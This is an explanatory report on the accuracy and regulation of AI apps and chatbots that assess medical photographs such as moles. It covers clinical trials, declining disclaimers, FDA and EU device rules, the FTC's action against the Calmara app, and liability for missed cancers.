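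A text-only trial of chatbots at Oxford University found a similar gap. The 1,298 participants received descriptions of medical problems and used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a method of their own choice to decide what to do. When given the full descriptions directly, the chatbots identified the condition 95% of the time but recommended the right action 56% of the time. People using the same chatbots named the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. They chose the right action no more often than people using other methods, mostly search engines.

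Participants often left out important details, and some ignored a correct diagnosis. Wording also affected the advice when two people told GPT-4o about the same kind of emergency, a bleed around the brain. One wrote that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly and was advised to seek immediate care. The other described a "terrible headache" and was advised to rest in a dark room.

The chatbots were leading models in late 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. A photograph would also show details that people find hard to describe, such as a mole's colour. But it can't show that the mole has doubled in size or that the person has a fever, so a tool still has to ask about symptoms and changes over time.

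### What SkinVision users did next

Insurance claims from the Dutch study give a partial record of what users actually did. During the year, 6.0% of users had a claim for a cancer or precancerous lesion, compared with 4.6% of similar non-users. For benign growths and moles, the figures were 5.9% and 1.7%.

| Group | Cancer claims | Claims for benign growths or moles |
|---|---|---|
| Users with at least one high-risk rating | 6.3% | 9.9% |
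| Similar non-users | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Users with only low-risk ratings | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Similar non-users | 2.6% | 1.7% |

Users with a high-risk rating were much more likely to have a claim, which suggests that some of them acted on the rating. But at most 19% of them had a claim for a cancer, precancerous lesion or benign growth. The claims leave out ordinary GP visits, so the rest may have seen a GP who wasn't worried, received a correction from SkinVision's dermatologists, or done nothing.

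Some people saw specialists even though the app had given them only low-risk ratings. This group had twice as many claims for benign growths as similar people who didn't use the app, probably because many were already worried about their skin. In the same group, 331 people had a skin cancer claim. The data don't link claims to photographs, so the app may have missed some of these cancers, while others may have been in spots that nobody photographed.

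People who have already decided to see a doctor may react differently. The pilot study included 50 patients who had contacted a Dutch general practice. Half said they would stay at home if they got a low-risk rating, lead researcher Marlies Wakkee told a conference covered by The Hospitalist. This would save many needless visits, but it could harm people whose cancer the app missed. An app with a sensitivity of 83% would wrongly reassure 170 of every 1,000 people with cancer, and about 85 of them would stay at home if they reacted as the patients in the pilot said they would. Wakkee's team is now studying what people actually do.

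### Do disclaimers help?

Many tools add a disclaimer that they are not a doctor, but chatbots do this less than they used to. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, sent 500 skin pictures, 500 mammograms and 500 chest X-rays to models released between 2023 and 2025. With each skin picture, they asked, "What does this image of my skin mean?" They report that, across all three kinds of picture, the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% for the 2023 models to 1.05% for the 2025 models.

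The second figure is hard to reconcile with the results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, included a disclaimer in 26% of its replies about skin and 69% of those about chest X-rays. A simple average of the four models across all three kinds of picture is about 10%.

On skin pictures, the rate fell at every company:

| Company | Earlier model | 2025 model |
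|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo (2023), 11.8% | GPT-4.5, 0% |
| xAI | Grok Beta (2023), 3.3% | Grok 3, 0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024), 33.8% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 26.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), 15–24% across all picture types | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.1% |

The simple average for skin pictures, however, barely changed, from 7.6% in 2023 to 7.3% in 2025. The 2023 group included only OpenAI and xAI models, and Google's higher rate in 2025 offset their decline.

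Sharma and colleagues counted only statements about the model's limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and not advice to consult a doctor. They would therefore have recorded no disclaimer in a reply that said "this could be melanoma, see a dermatologist this week", although that is much more useful to a patient than "I am an AI". The study doesn't show whether such advice also became less common.

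It also didn't test whether disclaimers change what people do. A disclaimer that appears with every answer can't help someone decide whether a particular mole needs attention, and it could do some harm. People in Swain and colleagues' experiment were less inclined to follow advice from AI alone, so a reminder that no doctor has checked the result might make some people ignore a correct warning as well as a false reassurance.

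In that experiment, the odds that people intended to follow the advice were 2.9 times higher for a high-risk result than for a low-risk one. A specific instruction, such as "Your mole has grown, so book a GP appointment this week, even though the photograph looks harmless", will probably do more good than a general warning that the tool can make mistakes.

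## Which rules apply, and who answers for a wrong result?

An app sold for diagnosing skin problems from photographs is a medical device in the US, the EU and the UK, and its manufacturer has to show that it is safe and works. A general-purpose chatbot can assess the same photograph without counting as a medical device if its developer doesn't intend it for diagnosis. EU law requires that home users be warned when a device has failed to give a valid result, but none of the main device rules specifically requires testing with blank or irrelevant photographs.

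### Why image-reading software is a device in the US

US law exempts some software that helps health professionals make decisions. The FDA's current guidance on this exemption is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. To qualify, software has to meet all four criteria in the table.

| Criterion | An app that diagnoses patients' photographs |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images | Fails |
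| It works with medical information, such as records or clinical guidelines | Fails, because its input is an image |
| It makes recommendations to a health professional | Fails if patients are the users |
| The professional can check the basis for each recommendation | There is no professional to check it |

Failing the first criterion is enough, so the same software would still be a device if the company sold it only to dermatologists.

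The FDA counts dermatology pictures as medical images, along with any other picture that software analyses for a medical purpose, even if someone took it for another reason. If the woman with the dark mole uploaded a holiday snapshot that showed her calf, it would be a medical image.

Two of the FDA's examples of devices closely resemble existing apps. One analyses a picture of a lesion to determine whether it is malignant or benign, similar to SkinVision's rating of low or high risk. The other gives a ranked list of possible diagnoses based on how an abnormality looks in an image, much as First Derm's product does.

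An app that advised patients from typed symptoms alone would pass the first criterion because it doesn't use pictures, but it would still be a device because its users aren't health professionals. The fourth criterion addresses automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion.

The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. This applies only if the software meets the other criteria, so it excludes image-reading tools. The law firm Covington (2026) concludes that the new guidance is not a fundamental shift toward deregulation.

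FDA guidance isn't legally binding, but the statute itself excludes image-analysing software from the exemption for decision-support software. The FDA doesn't review every device before sale, since it chooses not to enforce its requirements for some functions it considers low-risk. An app that could wrongly reassure someone with melanoma seems unlikely to qualify as low-risk.

### Can a company call its tool an image search?

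First Derm's description of its product as a search engine matters because device law depends on what the manufacturer intends the product to do. But regulators don't have to accept the company's label. Under US regulations, evidence of intended use includes advertising and the circumstances in which a company sells the product. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, promotional material also counts.

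EU guidance on software leaves "simple search" outside device law. The term covers retrieving records or information, as a library catalogue does, but not interpreting a medical image to identify findings. In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) rejects general disclaimers such as "this is not a medical device" if the company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

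A textbook or an ordinary image search leaves the reader to compare the pictures. First Derm's software compares them itself, ranks the results and gives advice based on them, which is hard to distinguish from the FDA's example of a ranked list. A regulator would have good grounds to treat it as a device, although the decision would depend on all of the company's claims. A disclaimer such as "information only" would be more convincing on a tool that showed everyone the same pictures of skin diseases.

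### EU device classes and the AI Act's new dates

The EU sorts medical devices into classes by risk. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen someone's health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Before sale, any product in class IIa or above needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check devices.

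A missed melanoma can be fatal, so a strict reading of the rules could put a mole-checking app in class III. A company might reply that its app only suggests whether to see a doctor, who then makes the diagnosis. This argument is weaker when the app rates a mole as low-risk, because the user may then never see a doctor.

The European Commission proposed changes to Rule 11 in December 2025. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the Commission wants to match software classes more closely to clinical risk and avoid classifying software too high. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes the changes as modest, since almost all medical device software would still be at least class IIa. The European Parliament is due to vote on the wider reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre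 la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

An AI-based device that needs a notified body's assessment is generally also "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, which adds duties on matters such as data quality, accuracy and robustness. These duties have not started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the law firm Cooley reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July. Another law firm, Freshfields, gives the new start date for AI in medical devices as 2 August 2028.

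The Commission had wanted to go further and exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act, but the Council and Parliament rejected this in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The amendment does let the Commission limit specific AI Act duties where device law already gives the same protection. The pending device reform could reopen the question, because the Commission's proposal would make device law the primary framework (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

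A skin app on sale in the EU today still needs clinical evidence and, in most cases, a notified body's certificate under device law. The delay only postpones the AI Act's additional duties for high-risk systems until August 2028.

### NICE and pictures taken in clinics

The MHRA also treats software as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis. NICE separately considers whether the health service in England should use a particular device. In a 2025 assessment, NICE allowed NHS services to use Skin Analytics' DERM for three years while they collected more evidence. It limited a second tool, Moleanalyzer Pro, to research.

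NICE's decision covers adults whom a GP has already referred with suspected skin cancer. Unlike a person at home, these patients have clinic staff to choose the lesions and photograph them through a dermatoscope, and they are already in a service that can arrange a biopsy.

The type of picture alone can greatly affect how many melanomas the software misses. The network Vollmer and colleagues tested missed far more on ordinary close-ups than on dermoscopic pictures. NICE's support for DERM therefore doesn't extend to phone apps, even those with similar software.

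### Chatbots and intended use

None of the FDA's 32 examples of device software is a general-purpose chatbot. Under US regulations, a company's knowledge that customers use its product for an unapproved purpose does not by itself make that purpose the intended use. ChatGPT therefore does not become a medical device just because OpenAI knows that people send it photographs of their moles.

In their terms, AI companies mostly avoid presenting their chatbots as diagnostic tools. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement from a licensed professional. When the company launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In its 2025 guide for developers, Anthropic said Claude could analyse general medical images but warned that it was not designed for complex scans such as CTs and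 MRIs, and that its answers were no substitute for professional advice.

Google's 2025 terms for developers were stricter and barred the use of Gemini in clinical practice, for medical advice, or in any way that requires clearance from a device regulator. A developer who built a skin-diagnosis app on Gemini would have broken those terms, even if the app was accurate.

xAI's public message was very different. In October 2024, its founder Elon Musk invited users of X to submit X-rays, MRI scans and other medical images to xAI's chatbot, Grok.

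Statements like Musk's could help a regulator argue that a company intends its chatbot to interpret medical pictures. OpenAI's position is also less simple than its terms suggest, because the company promotes improvements in ChatGPT's health answers, including better recognition of urgent cases. A regulator could treat that as general health information or as evidence of a medical purpose. Dolphin and Knowles's test of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed that the terms don't stop the models from answering.

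When a company builds another company's chatbot model into its own skin app, the app company is normally the manufacturer under device law, because it decides what the app is for and sells it under its own name. It has to answer for the app's results even if it cannot inspect or retrain the model.

The EU's AI Act divides supervision in a similar way. The amended Act gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for an AI system if the same company or group also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as with ChatGPT. A skin app that another company builds on OpenAI's model normally remains under national authorities. The EU also makes exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisor, so a chatbot that became a medical device might fall under a national authority as well.

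### Calmara's photographs of a vase and a cake

The photograph tool Calmara left the market after the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, investigated its claims. HeHealth, a health technology startup, had launched it in March 2024. Users uploaded a picture of a partner's penis and received a verdict of "Clear!" or "Hold!!!", according to The 19th (2024). A disclaimer said the partner was not necessarily free of all sexually transmitted infections.

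When the Los Angeles Times tested Calmara, the app gave the all-clear to pictures of a penis-shaped vase and a penis-shaped cake, according to The Daily Beast's *App That Claims to Detect STDs With Pics Diagnosed a Penis Cake*. Calmara correctly gave a "Hold!!!" for multiple pictures of infections, according to HSJ Chronicle's reprint of the investigation. But it missed a severe case of syphilis and an ulcer from chancroid, a bacterial infection, and it often flagged harmless bumps as suspicious.

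These results show that Calmara could accept an object as a body part and label it healthy, but they can't provide an error rate because journalists chose the pictures. One likely reason is that its developers had trained the AI to detect visible symptoms such as marks and lesions, which a smooth vase doesn't have. Calmara also had only two possible results, "Clear!" and "Hold!!!", and neither suited a photograph it should have rejected.

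The vase and cake do not appear in the letter that the FTC (2024) sent to HeHealth on 11 July. Its staff concentrated on the evidence for the company's claims, which included an accuracy of up to 94.4% for more than ten conditions. They raised several problems:

- Some of the pictures used for training and testing came from people who had never had a diagnostic test, so nobody had confirmed whether they were infected.
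- HeHealth's main study tested the model on a relatively small number of pictures.
- The study covered four STIs, although the company claimed to detect ten or more conditions.
- Four of the study's five authors worked for HeHealth or were its paid consultants.
- Someone with an infection but no symptoms would be far less likely to get an accurate result.

The last problem is that a photograph can't rule out an infection that causes no visible change, even if the photograph and the input check are perfect, so no picture could support the result "Clear!"

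The FTC also asked about privacy. The person in the photograph was often not the user, and HeHealth had advertised that it kept the people in the pictures anonymous.

HeHealth agreed to close Calmara and a second photograph app by 15 July, and Quartz reports that it shut both down. The company also promised to delete customers' personal information and refund US customers who had unfulfilled purchases and replied to its refund notice. FTC staff then closed the inquiry without deciding whether HeHealth had broken the law, partly because Calmara had few US users and sales. They had already warned the company that future unsupported health claims could cost it up to $51,744 per violation.

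The FTC had previously acted against two mole apps, MelApp and Mole Detective. Its powers don't depend on whether a product is a medical device, so they could also apply to a chatbot company that exaggerated its model's accuracy on skin photographs. But advertising law is a poor way to enforce input checks. If HeHealth had made only claims that its evidence supported, Calmara might have gone on approving photographs of vases without giving the FTC the same grounds to object.

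App stores can act without waiting for a regulator. Apple's review guidelines allow the company to reject a medical app if it can't validate the accuracy the app claims for a health measurement. However, Calmara was available through its own website, so removing it from an app store would not have stopped people from using it.

### Duties to detect bad photographs

The EU's Medical Device Regulation comes closest to requiring an input check. Under it, software for phones must account for surrounding conditions, including varying light. If a device is for people without medical training, the manufacturer must also consider how their technique and surroundings are likely to vary. Where appropriate, such a device must warn the user when it has failed to give a valid result.

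An app that labels a carpet as a benign mole has not given a valid result, so the manufacturer should be able to explain why it gave no warning. But the regulation has no specific requirement for irrelevant photographs and sets no maximum error rate for accepting them. The manufacturer decides how to test for the problem, and the notified body decides whether the tests are adequate. Two apps with very different input checks could therefore meet the same general requirement.

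The AI Act will also require high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings. This requirement is similarly general, and it won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

In its guidance on decision support, the US FDA recommends that software alert health professionals to missing, corrupted or unexpected input. This would be useful for photograph apps, but the recommendation is part of the conditions for the exemption, which these apps can't use. The guidance doesn't cover the requirements for software that is a device. The FDA can ask about unsuitable pictures when it reviews a particular product, so some authorised products may have been tested on them even though there is no general test.

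To close this gap without choosing a technical method, a regulator could require each manufacturer to report how often its app accepts blank pictures and photographs of everyday objects, healthy skin or the wrong body part, and how often it rejects suitable photographs from the public.

### Reporting harm after release

Manufacturers must keep monitoring a device after releasing it. In the US, they normally have 30 calendar days to report to the FDA after learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The EU limit is 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and 2 days for a serious public health threat. Great Britain introduced stricter monitoring rules in June 2025.

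These deadlines begin only when the company learns of a possible problem. If an app wrongly rates a melanoma as harmless, the diagnosis may come a year later at a hospital whose staff don't know the patient used the app, and the patient may not connect the two events either. A low number of incident reports is therefore weak evidence that an app rarely misses cancer.

Companies could find more of these cases by asking users a few months later what happened, or by linking results to users' medical records with their permission. The Dutch insurer study of SkinVision lacked such a link.

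If a chatbot is not a medical device, its developer doesn't have these reporting duties under device law. The developer could still learn about a missed cancer from a complaint or a lawsuit, but would not have to tell a device regulator.

### Claims for compensation

Regulators can restrict or withdraw a product, but a person harmed by it usually needs a separate legal claim to get compensation. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which sets new rules for such claims, expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

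Under the directive, a company can't use a contract term to exclude its liability to an injured person, so a disclaimer in an app's terms is not a complete defence. Courts must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The company can try to rebut this presumption.

Suppose the woman accidentally photographs her carpet, the app labels the picture a benign mole, and a doctor finds a melanoma on her calf a year later. She could argue that the app should have warned her that the result was invalid. If the court agreed that the missing warning broke EU device law, she would have a strong argument that the app was defective. She would still have to show that the false result delayed her diagnosis and that the delay made her illness worse. This would be difficult if she had never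 planned to see a doctor.

In the US, claims against the company over a wrong result depend largely on state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product under product liability law. If it doesn't, the claimant may have to prove that the company was negligent. If a dermatologist reviewed the photograph, they or their employer may also be liable for a careless mistake.

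The woman would also need evidence of what she uploaded. If the service had deleted the picture to protect her privacy, as ModelDerm's server does, she might be unable to prove that it showed a carpet. An app could avoid this by saving the photograph, the result and the software version on the user's phone, where she could keep or delete them.
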